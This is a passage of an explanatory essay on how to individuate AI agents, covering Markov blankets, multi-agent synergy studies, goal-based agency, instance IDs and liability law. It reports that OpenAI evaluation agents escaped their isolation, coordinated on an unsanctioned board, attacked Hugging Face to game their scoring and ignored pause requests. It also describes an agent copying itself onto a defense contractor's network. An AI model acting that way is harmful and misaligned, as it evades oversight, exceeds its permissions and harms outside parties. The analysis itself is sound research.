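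Other variables satisfy it too. The false claim passes from assistant 1's reasoning to its output, then to the stored note, then to assistant 2's context, and finally to the edit. If each step depends only on the step before, any of the three middle steps is a blanket:

| Blanket | On assistant 1's side | On assistant 2's side |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1's output | Its reasoning | Stored note, assistant 2's context, edit |
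| Stored note | Reasoning, output | Assistant 2's context, edit |
| Assistant 2's context | Reasoning, output, stored note | Edit |

The store can therefore be on either side or between them. Requiring the smallest possible blanket, which some writers call a Markov boundary (*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, 2025), doesn't help because each of these blankets has only one variable. The formula is also symmetric, so it doesn't determine which side is the agent.

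In a longer-running system, the store's current contents might not be a blanket. Suppose both assistants read a note and someone then deletes it. The note is still in both contexts, but the store's current contents no longer explain why. The blanket would have to include the store's whole history. If the provider sometimes changes the shared model, the blanket would also have to include the model's version, because both assistants' behavior would change together even with the same notes.

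Knowing the blanket can even create a connection. Suppose two assistants write notes independently and the store shows only the day's total number of notes, which is five. If we then learn that assistant 1 wrote three, assistant 2 must have written two. Likewise, power surges and movement are normally unrelated, but if the burglar alarm has gone off and there was no surge, movement becomes more likely. For the assistants, a log of each note and its author would avoid this problem.

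*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) argues more generally that, in systems kept away from equilibrium, the lack of a direct connection between inside and outside doesn't guarantee a blanket. Early researchers on the free energy principle had expected blankets wherever that connection was missing, an intuition that came from networks without loops. Two assistants that both read from and write to one store form a loop, so the lack of a direct link between them isn't enough to make the store's current contents a blanket.

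### Are blankets in the world or in the model?

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature has confused two uses of Markov blankets. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for reasoning with a model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. They don't rule out the second use, but they say it needs further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics can't establish. In the alarm example, for instance, the burglar and the cat belong to the movement's blanket, but nobody would call them its physical boundary.

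Their article drew 35 commentaries. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both kinds of blanket are the same construct, applied in one case to static inference and in the other to systems that change randomly over time. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between treating blankets as useful tools and treating them as real boundaries. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, also challenge the article's view of blankets.

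Other commentators were closer to the critics. Spector and Graham (2022) object that the principle doesn't indicate which large-scale or small-scale variables to use. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) distinguishes learning by observation from learning by intervention. Learning by intervention requires a thinker to represent its own boundary, and the paper suggests that this puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". In their response, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues also criticize the indiscriminate use of blankets.

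*One person's modus ponens* (2022) responds to the objection that some interesting systems have no blanket by citing a proof that, as the number of dimensions grows, essentially all systems have one. The proof uses a weaker definition, that of "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. But if nearly everything has a blanket, having one does not set agents apart, so this defense makes blankets less useful for finding them.

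In practice, researchers often choose the blanket themselves. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) says that anyone who models a robot or an animal this way has to design a blanket, and that the appropriate choice among nested blankets depends on the goal. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection* describes an algorithm for finding blankets that change over time, but notes that its definition of an object type is specific to an environment.

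The formula could still help the company check a boundary it has already chosen. If the assistants' actions remain correlated after engineers account for the notes, the model's version and the incoming bugs, something else probably connects them, such as files left on a shared test server.

### Tests on groups of language agents

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to run Kenton and colleagues' algorithms, or a Markov blanket test, on language agents. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) is instead about how agents can help people look for causes in data. The closest experiments test whether a group of agents behaves as more than a collection of individuals.

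In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looks for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but none provides alone. For example, if the proposer and evaluator each pick one of their two possible answers at random, neither answer alone predicts which code the harness will edit, but the two together determine it.

Riedl had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona, and in the third, they received a persona and an instruction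 to think about what the others might do.

One of his measures is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess adjusted for the target, and I is mutual information. S is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions add up to. A second measure tests how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error. The table gives p-values for whether each measure was above zero, after corrections for bias.

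| Condition | Group measure S | Three agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.974 |
| Persona | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.846 |
| Persona and thinking about others | 0.02 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl concludes that prompts can turn an aggregate of agents into an integrated collective, but the evidence is mixed. In the uncorrected version of the test, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5% expected by chance from a well-calibrated test. The result therefore depends on pooling many groups. Groups in the three conditions solved the task about equally often. In the third condition, adding a third agent to the most informative pair gave almost no further information. Synergy alone didn't predict success, although it helped when the agents' guesses also contained overlapping information (p = 0.014). All these results come from one game, though Riedl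 found similar synergy with three other large models.

Riedl's calculation starts with ten agents, each with its own variable, so it can't show that ten was the right number. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) recommend the same kind of analysis for attention heads (components inside a language model), teams of agents, and people working with AI. A researcher could therefore treat one agent as a part in one study and as the whole in another. Riedl and Rosas also argue that perfectly cloned parts provide only redundant information. Riedl's agents that received only the rules had the same model and prompt, yet still showed synergy. Riedl attributes the differences between them to randomness in the model's responses, so sharing weights did not make them clones in this sense.

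*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) also fixes the boundary before measuring. It estimates how much an agent's actions influence later states of its environment, and it treats the prompt, which may include memories, as part of what determines the agent's policy. If we applied this to assistant 2 and treated its notes store as part of the environment, writing a note would count as influence, but if we treated the store as part of the assistant, the note would count only if it later led to some action outside.

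## Can many instances with shared goals be one agent?

Riedl's statistics measure how closely the members of a group act together, regardless of their goals. Arbel and colleagues propose to count AI agents by their goals, defining an agent as an entity, or a collection of entities, that acts to bring about a relatively coherent set of goals. By this definition, a thousand instances could be one agent if they act toward the same goals, and two instances of the same model could be separate agents if their goals differ.

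### Counting agents by their goals

Arbel and colleagues borrow John Locke's view that mental states belong to the same thinker if they are disposed to interact with one another and not with anyone else's. For example, a belief that it is raining and a desire to stay dry belong to one person if together they make her take an umbrella. If one person believes it is raining and another wants to stay dry, neither has a reason to take an umbrella.

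For AI, they need only the outward part of this account. A collection of instances is an agent if it behaves as though it were rationally pursuing goals, whether or not anything in it is conscious. This is enough because they want to influence AI systems through rewards and penalties. A penalty deters a harmful act only if it gets in the way of the goal behind the act.

Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to six sources: the training data, the examples and rewards that developers use to teach values, those they use to teach problem-solving, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the environment. The software company's two assistants share the first three because they use the same model, but their prompts and tasks differ. So we can't tell whether their goals match by looking only at the weights or only at the prompts.

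Goals with the same wording can also differ. A climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when her friend gets there. Philosophers call such goals indexical, because they refer to whoever has them. Two copies of assistant 2 are rivals if each has the goal "I fix this bug", but if each has the goal "this bug gets fixed", either one can stop when the other succeeds.

### Anna and Betty

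Arbel and colleagues illustrate their proposal with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents.

Now suppose that both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to whatever Betty does, and she may give Betty her savings so that no court can seize them. Arbel and colleagues say the law should treat these twins as one agent and punish both.

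They use no numbers, but a small example shows how the cases differ. Suppose Betty can gain 10 by breaking a rule, the fine is 15, and both twins stay at 0 if she obeys. In the last column, each twin is as satisfied as whichever of them does better.

| Who pays the fine | Betty's result if she cares only about herself | Both twins' result if either's success satisfies both |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 10 |
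| Betty | −5 | 0 |
| Each twin | −5 | −5 |

Fining Betty is enough to deter her if she cares only about herself. If the twins share their successes, fining Betty leaves them no worse off than if she had obeyed, and Anna can raise their result to 10 by confessing in her place. The twins end up worse off than if Betty had obeyed only if both are fined.

This is a good argument that penalties should follow goals, but a less convincing one that the twins who share their successes are one agent. A prosecutor can charge two conspirators with the same crime without treating them as one person. The twins also have separate information. If Betty keeps the crime secret, Anna can't confess to it, even if she is willing. On Locke's account, they would then be two thinkers, because Betty's beliefs and Anna's desires would not be working together. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm has the same problem with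 the person and the robot that share a utility.

So shared goals are probably not enough. The members also have to exchange information and adjust to one another in pursuing those goals.

### Six difficulties

In practice, it may be hard to find out which instances share goals. Arbel and colleagues return to their story of the AI agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defense contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why it would be hard to sort the AIs involved into agents:

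1. In a swarm, it is hard to see where one bundle of beliefs and desires ends and the next begins.
2. Models from different companies can work together. The copies of Claude in the story cooperate with instances of GPT-7 and Qwen and with Amazon's Alexa, so a goal may extend across several models.
3. An agent's weights, prompt and context may all change gradually, as with the Ship of Theseus.
4. Some instances exist only for one small job, while others may run for years. The Qwen instances have gone by the time the FBI arrives.
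5. Someone can copy an agent's weights alone, its weights and prompt, or its whole conversation as well. Two copies may each inherit a different part of the original's psychology.
6. Nobody can yet read an agent's goals from its weights, so observers have to infer them from behavior.

The sixth difficulty, that engineers cannot read an AI's goals directly, makes the others worse. If the reviewer approves every fix it sees, it may be looking for errors and finding none, or it may be trying to finish quickly. Two reviewers with the same goal could also behave differently because they had different information. Reading goals directly would make even a large swarm easier to sort, but engineers would still have to decide how far two sets of goals could differ before they belonged to two agents. As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity designed to give AIs a reason to sort themselves.

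### When is a group an agent?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about groups of people. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organized groups are agents in their own right. List says in an interview, Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), that an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with its environment in pursuit of them.

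A crowd moving through a public square fails this test, even if it forms patterns that nobody planned. A company can pass because its accounts and reports represent its situation, its board sets goals, and its staff act on those goals. List describes such groups as arguably the first artificial agents and names the Roman Catholic Church as one of the oldest still in existence.

The software company's assistants only partly meet these conditions. Their notes store represents the state of the program, and together they can change it. But each assistant has its own task, and nothing sets a goal for the pair. If the company added a coordinator that gave both assistants a common goal and changed their tasks when one failed, the case for a group agent would be stronger.

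Franklin asked List in October 2026 whether recent incidents involving AI systems were early signs of group agency or still the work of collections of individuals. List pointed to research on aggregation, which studies what happens when people pool their judgments. In the 1990s, the political scientist Nicholas Miller used a class's multiple-choice exams to create an imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer. This student did much better than the average real student.

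List explains the result by Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

or about 78%. The advantage grows with the number of voters. It would be smaller for instances that share weights and so tend to err together.

A group can therefore be more accurate than its members, but that doesn't make it an agent. Miller's imaginary student, for example, has no goals and takes no actions. A swarm that only votes on answers may not be an agent either.

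### Three votes that contradict one another

Voting can leave a group with a set of beliefs that no sensible agent would hold. Suppose three instances review a fix for the export crash. The company will release the fix only if it stops the crash (P) and leaves the calendar working (Q).

| | P: it stops the crash | Q: the calendar still works | P and Q: release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
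| Instance 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Instance 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each instance is consistent, but most accept that the fix works, most accept that it is safe, and most reject the claim that it is both. If the group acted on all three votes, it would hold contradictory views.

Such contradictions need not be rare. If each instance tossed a coin for P and another for Q, a group of three would contradict itself in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. In a very large group the figure would approach 25%, because each claim would have an even chance of winning a majority but only about a quarter of the members would accept both. Real instances don't answer at random, and copies that had read the same context would probably agree more often. The problem arises when members have different information, which is also when consulting several of them is most useful.

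List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a cleverer voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. No rule can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, gives all members equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way. A group has to give up at least one of these requirements, and there are several ways to do so:

- It can vote on P and Q and derive the rest. The company then releases the fix, although two of the three instances would reject it.
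- It can vote only on whether to release the fix. The answer is no, but the group has no view about what is wrong with it.
- It can vote in sequence and let earlier answers bind later ones. If it votes on P, then on "P and Q", it accepts P and rejects the release, so it must reject Q even though two instances accept Q. Voting on P and Q first would give the opposite decision.
- It can let one instance decide everything, in which case the other two no longer affect the group's view.

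The sequential method needs a record of earlier answers and a rule for applying them. In software, a coordinator or the harness could supply both. A group of instances therefore needs some structure beyond its members' votes to act consistently over time.

The first method also gives List and Pettit a reason to take group agents seriously. The group approves the release although most of its members don't, so we can't work out its view of each proposition from the members' views of that proposition alone. But consistency isn't enough for agency, since a spreadsheet can also derive "P and Q" from P and Q.

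### Groups of instances as organizations

Variengien (2026) applies the comparison with human groups more widely in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*. He argues that weights, instances and personas can't be used to answer questions about power, values, conflict or making a deal, because all three are too closely tied to the computing machinery. He proposes treating a group of instances as an organization when they coordinate their actions.

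Comparing a swarm of instances to a trade union or a firm is useful when someone wants to make a deal with it. Suppose a company wants a swarm to stop using one of the company's servers. An agreement with one instance is of little use if the others can ignore it. With a union or a firm, we would ask who has authority to commit the members and what happens to those who break the agreement. We can ask the same about the swarm without first deciding whether its weights or its persona is the "real" AI.

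Variengien also thinks it matters which notion of self the AIs adopt. Instances that regard every copy as themselves may pool their efforts more readily than instances that identify with a single run.

However, calling a swarm an organization doesn't settle how many agents there are, because we still have to find out which kind of organization it resembles. Variengien's human examples range from freelancers to nation-states and social movements. A state can meet List's three conditions, but a movement whose members agree on little may not.

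AI groups also differ from human ones in ways that weaken the comparison. A firm can't copy its best engineer overnight, memories included, so its number of employees is some indication of its resources, but the number of instances in a swarm may be very little indication. Employees also have goals outside the firm that limit what it can ask of them, while an instance started for a single task may have few such goals.

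Some groups may last only a few days and make no effort to survive. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay about the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, likens swarms to "autonomous digital corporations". But it points out that the agents in that incident did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on, as they might have if their objective had been to survive a shutdown.

### The Hugging Face incident

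In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to exchange messages. Many then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a useful test of whether many instances can be one agent because nobody had organized them.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research for six days in total. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research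 model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Counting by weights would give two agents here, and counting by instances would give about 700 attackers. If we count by goals, the number depends on how we interpret their behavior.

The agents' shared goal and joint attack on Hugging Face are evidence for treating them as one collective agent. Many of them had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They wanted to find a general way to get a passing score anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack soon joined in.

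They also divided the work. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. This coordinator had taken over notes and projects from an earlier agent with less budget remaining, so the group's work could continue after a member stopped contributing. The agents developed rules for claiming, pausing and vetoing work. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding. A teammate considered the rule against anyone else changing the file, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

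Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One noted in its reasoning that it would stop running before the experiment produced any result, so only its peers could benefit. This behavior looks like that of the twins who are satisfied if either succeeds.

Some evidence favors counting the instances as many agents. Each began with its own task and budget, and most kept a consistent name on the board. They sometimes traded favors, with one offering to maintain another's work in exchange for the same. After a case of mistaken identity and worries about impersonation, at least 19 agents published keys for signing messages, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. A group with a single point of view would have less need to bargain with its own members or check who was speaking.

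The agents also interfered with one another. Some ignored requests to pause, and one complained that somebody had overwritten its work. Another waited only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal before going ahead. The agent that first suggested one kind of risky experiment later prepared its own, but removed it because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit. This decision is hard to explain if the agent cared equally about every agent's success.

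The agents may also have shared a means without sharing a goal. Each agent's goal may have been only to pass its own task, and a general method would have served them all. Similarly, a thousand climbers might cooperate closely until they finished building a path up Kilimanjaro, yet have different goals, because each cared only about reaching the top herself.

There is a reasonable case that the agents met List's conditions for a loose group agent during the attack. The board held a shared picture of the situation, and most active members pursued a common objective and acted on it together. But the group had no reliable way to settle disagreements, and there may have been several overlapping groups, since agents with identical tasks formed their own teams. A group agent would also exist alongside its members, as a company exists alongside its employees. It seems best to describe the incident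 as the work of many agents that together formed a loose group agent for a few days.

We can't tell from the record whether the members were a single agent. The strongest evidence that they were is that some made sacrifices, but they may have given up little. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and one told its target that it had no score left to lose. An agent giving up a likely pass to help the rest would be stronger evidence.

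The agents' reasons for cooperating are also uncertain. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help peers. But they may have treated messages on the board as instructions, and a researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that is following instructions could do the same work as one that shares the group's goal.

Researchers might separate these explanations by making a successful method usable by only one agent and seeing whether the others still helped. METR couldn't run such a test because OpenAI had restricted access to the main model after the incident. A large fraction of the agents also stopped at once early on July 12, so nobody knows whether the agents would have kept working together after finding what they were looking for.

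METR had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but this was too much text for people to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts. METR warns that the model may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, which would make the case for treating them as one agent look stronger than it is.

### Can we find goals before we find the agent?

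A more basic objection to counting agents by their goals is that a goal always belongs to someone. To say that Anna and Betty share a goal, we must already have identified Anna and Betty. If we must identify an agent before attributing goals to it, we can't use its goals to identify it.

Dennett's test of usefulness suggests a reply. He calls explaining a system by its beliefs and goals the intentional stance, and Arbel and colleagues cite his account. We work out what the system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, predict what it would therefore do, and check whether the predictions succeed.

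We can start with a provisional guess about what counts as one agent and revise it. People do this with companies when they predict a price cut from what "the firm" wants and later discover that two divisions are working against each other. For AI, instances are a convenient starting point because a harness keeps a separate history for each. We can then treat several instances as one agent and see whether our predictions improve. The argument isn't circular, since the starting units come from the software.

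If assistant 1 discovers that its note about the date code is wrong, assistant 2 will keep relying on the note unless assistant 1 corrects it or sends a message. If the two assistants were one agent, we would expect assistant 2 to stop as soon as assistant 1 made the discovery. Treating them as two agents with a shared store therefore gives the better prediction.

The agents in the July incident give a more mixed result. They believed that an automated judge would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI had set up no such check. Someone who attributed this belief and the goal of passing to the group could have predicted that it would work hard to get around the imaginary judge. But that person would have been wrong about the agent that withdrew its experiment to protect its own task.

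A group that counts as one agent should let us predict something about how its members respond to one another. Successful prediction alone isn't quite enough, because we can always combine unrelated agents. Suppose we treat assistant 2 and a stranger's travel planner as one agent that wants to fix bugs and book flights. Our predictions will be as good as before, but no better, because we have only combined two separate sets. The travel planner won't start fixing bugs if assistant 2 stops, whereas a teammate took over when the agent responsible for the shared file stopped responding.

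This makes the intentional stance a workable reply to the charge of circularity, but it won't always give a single count. One observer may predict the attack well by treating 700 agents as a single group, while another predicts it equally well by treating them as a dozen teams and their coordinators. If neither can predict anything the other misses, their observations give them no reason to prefer either count.

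## Which boundary do permissions and liability need?

A court or a bank often has to act before people agree on how many agents there are. It can set a workable boundary by rule without settling what an agent is. The law already treats a company as one legal person even though its staff, managers and shareholders keep changing, so a supplier can bill the company without deciding whether it has beliefs.

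The software company with the two assistants needs boundaries for three jobs, and a boundary that suits one job may not suit the others.

| Job | What someone has to identify | In the broken calendar case |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what a process can do | The running program that holds a password or other credential | Assistant 2's harness, which can change code |
| Trace an action to someone answerable | A person or company | The software company, and perhaps its suppliers |
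| Act on the AI system itself | Whatever would produce the same behavior again | The note, the model's weights or both |

### Limiting what a process can do

The company can limit a process by controlling its credentials. To use a service, a program usually presents a token, a string of characters that the service checks before allowing the request. Arbel and colleagues apply this to their AI agent that starts seventeen copies of itself. One copy could have a token for inspecting network settings but not changing them, and another could have a token for purchases of up to $100. The bank checks only whether the token covers the purchase. It doesn't need to know whether two copies are the same agent, or whether either will still exist tomorrow.

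Offices already work this way. When an employee logs in to the chat service Slack, the software checks her token, not whether she is psychologically continuous with the person who logged in yesterday. If someone steals her laptop, the company can cancel her token without changing anybody else's.

But a token controls what a process can do, not what can influence it. Assistant 2 had permission to change the date code, so no check on its token would have stopped the bad fix. Tokens are also of limited use for tracing what happened. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues point out that a token normally works with one service, so it can't link an agent's activity across sites or link a subagent to the agent that started it. Internet addresses aren't reliable either, because they can change and several users may share one.

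Standards bodies have begun to work on these problems. Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which makes agent identity and authentication a core research priority. In a concept paper, NIST considers how to adapt existing identity standards to systems with several agents. Srinivasan also describes the OpenTelemetry project's common format for recording agents' actions and tool calls. She thinks a law requiring companies to use such tools is still missing.

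### An identifier for each instance

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving each instance of an AI system an ID, much as an aircraft has a tail number that people can use to look up its maintenance history. The ID contains a unique identifier, such as "system:instance", whose first half is the same for every instance of a system. It also contains or links to other information about the instance, called attributes. They tentatively suggest including a description of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any instances that started this one or that it started.

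An instance here is one user's history of interaction with a system. The history can branch, and the system behind it can change, so Chan and colleagues suggest rules for assigning new IDs:

| Event | What happens to the ID |
|---|---|
| A user starts a new chat | The deployer (the organization running the system) creates a new ID |
| A user reopens a saved session | The old ID stays, since earlier incidents may help explain later behavior |
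| A user regenerates a reply and continues both versions | Each branch gets its own ID, with a link to the original |
| An instance starts a subagent | The subagent's ID links to its parent's |
| Someone combines two instances | The combination gets a new ID, with links to both |
| Someone fine-tunes the system | The system half changes and links to the old one |
| The deployer switches the underlying model | The system half changes |

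There is no rule for a change to an instance's notes or tools, although an ID could list external memory among its attributes.

These rules can conflict with other accounts of when an agent persists. When the company moved assistant 2 to a new model, Zhao and Zhao would have called it the same agent, but under these rules half of its identifier would change. This hardly matters for tracing an action if the new ID links to the old one. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about copied conversations. If the copy's ID links to the original, investigators can find the same relevant history whether or not they count the shared part as belonging to the copy.

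In one case that Chan and colleagues imagine, a user's agent starts several subagents, possibly through different companies, and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each subagent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from these IDs back to the original agent and its user. The police might also have traced them through internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time.

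IDs can also help a deployer stop the right instance. Suppose an agent malfunctions and starts flooding discussion forums with messages. A forum can cancel the agent's token, but the agent can move to another forum. If several forums report the same ID to the deployer, the deployer can shut down that instance and leave its other customers' instances running.

A user could get around the scheme by pasting an old conversation into a new chat, which would leave no link between the two, or by running a model on her own computer without an ID. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach someone else's genuine ID to his own instance. Encryption and digital signatures help against these attacks, but Chan and colleagues still advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because a false match could lead people to accuse an innocent user.

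The information attached to an ID may also be wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

An ID for an instance doesn't by itself identify anyone who can answer for it. That takes what Chan and colleagues call identity binding, which is verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. A license plate does this for a car without showing the driver's name publicly. Similarly, an intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only for a legal claim. The person named need not be responsible for everything the agent did, since her manager or employer may share the blame.

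### A bad fix with two causes

Suppose assistant 1's false note was only part of the reason the calendar broke. Before changing the date code, assistant 2 used an outside search tool to find which features relied on it. The tool belonged to another firm, and its index was a week old, so it listed only the export feature and missed the calendar, which had started using the code three days earlier. Assistant 2 made the change, its reviewer approved it, and a clinic that relied on the calendar lost a day of appointments.

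Srinivasan proposes a log entry each time one agent passes work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. This would cover the reviewer, but it could miss the note, because assistant 1 left it in the shared store and never passed any work to assistant 2. Links between parents and subagents would miss the connection too, since neither assistant started the other. The log therefore has to include reads and writes:

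| Time | What acted | What it received | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Assistant 1 | The customer's crash report | Note 212, blaming the date code |
| 11:02 | Assistant 2 | Note 212 | A question about which features use the date code |
| 11:03 | Search tool, with an index one week old | The question | "Export only" |
| 11:05 | Assistant 2 | Note 212 and the tool's answer | A change to the date code |
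| 11:07 | Reviewer, started by assistant 2 | The change and the tool's answer | Approval |

Each entry would also need the instance's ID, the version of its model and instructions, the permission it used, and the companies that built and ran it. If an engineer approved the release, the log should include her approval and what she saw at the time. The note needs a version number because someone might edit it later, and investigators have to know which one assistant 2 read.

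The log gives the order of events, but one event can come before another without causing it. To test the causes, engineers could rerun assistant 2 from its saved context with the note removed, the tool's answer corrected, or both. They would need several runs of each, since the model's output varies. Suppose they ran each combination 20 times and counted how often the change broke the calendar:

| | Tool gives the old answer | Tool gives the correct answer |
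|---|---|---|
| Note 212 is in the store | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Note 212 is absent | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Removing the note lowers the failure rate by 90 percentage points, and correcting the tool lowers it by 85. The two effects add up to far more than the original 90% failure rate because the accident nearly always needed both mistakes. So the experiment shows that both mistakes mattered, but not how to divide the clinic's loss between the two companies. If the provider had already retired the model, the engineers couldn't run the test properly, since a different model might react differently to the same note.

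### California's AB 316 and the EU's two roles

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents it as a way to hold someone accountable when AI causes harm. According to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, it applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Defendants can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to an unreviewed machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also present evidence that others were at fault.

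Suppose the clinic sues the software company, the model's provider and the tool company. The software company used AI and the provider developed it, so neither could defend itself by saying that assistant 2 acted on its own. The tool company may fall outside the rule, because the statute defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and an ordinary search index might not qualify. But it would be strange for the company to claim that an ordinary index had acted autonomously.

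Under this rule, the defense fails whether the assistants are one agent or two. However, the rule only removes that defense, and the clinic still has to show why each company should pay. The software company can blame the old index. The tool company can reply that nobody should change code based on one search, and the provider can argue that it couldn't have foreseen either mistake.

The EU AI Act assigns duties in advance, mainly to the company that supplies an AI system (the provider) and the one that uses it (the deployer). The software company might be both, since it assembled the assistants and runs them. The model's developer supplied one component, and the tool company supplied another that assistant 2 used during the job. Srinivasan argues that the Act leaves gaps in such cases, because responsibility is spread across model providers, system providers, deployers and tool providers,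 and none of them can see the whole chain of decisions. A deployer may not know which other agents worked on its behalf. The Act can also require a company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues point out that this disclosure needn't identify the system.

Srinivasan's broader criticism is that both laws assume a single system with an identifiable developer and a person who authorized it to act. When one company's agent chooses another's during a task, no person may have chosen the combination. She describes how this strains three established legal ideas:

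- The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer selected the parts beforehand. This fits the search tool if an engineer connected it to assistant 2, but less well if an outside server added the tool in the middle of a session.
- An employer's liability for its workers depends on what it authorized them to do, and this becomes unclear when agents delegate to other companies' agents.
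- Courts can divide responsibility among several wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each one contributed.

Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of several companies loses the autonomy defense. That objection seems too strong, since the text covers every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI. Her point about dividing the loss is better, because each company can still blame the others, and without a log the clinic may be unable to show which is right.

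She suggests several rules legislators could adopt. Suppose the clinic lost $100,000. Under joint and several liability, it could collect the full amount from the software company, which would then have to pursue the tool company for a share. Under proportional fault, a court might make the software company pay $60,000 and the tool company $40,000, but it would need good evidence to choose those figures. Under a third rule, courts would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent was mainly responsible unless the developer proved otherwise, which would give it a strong reason to keep logs.

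Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian case that shows what a court may do without such evidence. A DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins was a child's father, and neither twin would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

### A corporation run by AI systems

These laws put pressure on people and companies. Arbel and colleagues call connecting an AI's action to a human "thin" identification. They argue that the law also needs "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals so that penalties can affect the systems' own choices. They compare this to a Walmart employee who attacks someone. If the law could punish only Walmart, the employee, who is best able to prevent the attack, would have little reason to do so. An AI's owner can't check its every decision, and trying to would defeat the purpose of delegating. The legal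 scholar Jack Balkin, whom they quote, disagrees and holds that the important question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings.

They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would list its owners, and a digital certificate would identify it. At the start, one AI manager would receive a master key to act for the A-corp and to issue limited tokens to other systems. Any action with a valid signature would count as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp couldn't escape liability by blaming a subagent.

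This solves thin identification, because investigators can trace a signature to the A-corp and then to its owners. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could make them pay more if, for example, they had given the A-corp too little money to cover likely claims or had used it to hide a fraud.

Thick identification is supposed to follow from the A-corp's ownership of property. An AI system needs computing power, and usually money, to pursue almost any goal. If the A-corp's manager gives the master key to a system with different goals, that system may spend the A-corp's resources on them or commit a wrong that the A-corp has to pay for. The manager therefore has a reason to share full control only with systems whose goals match its own.

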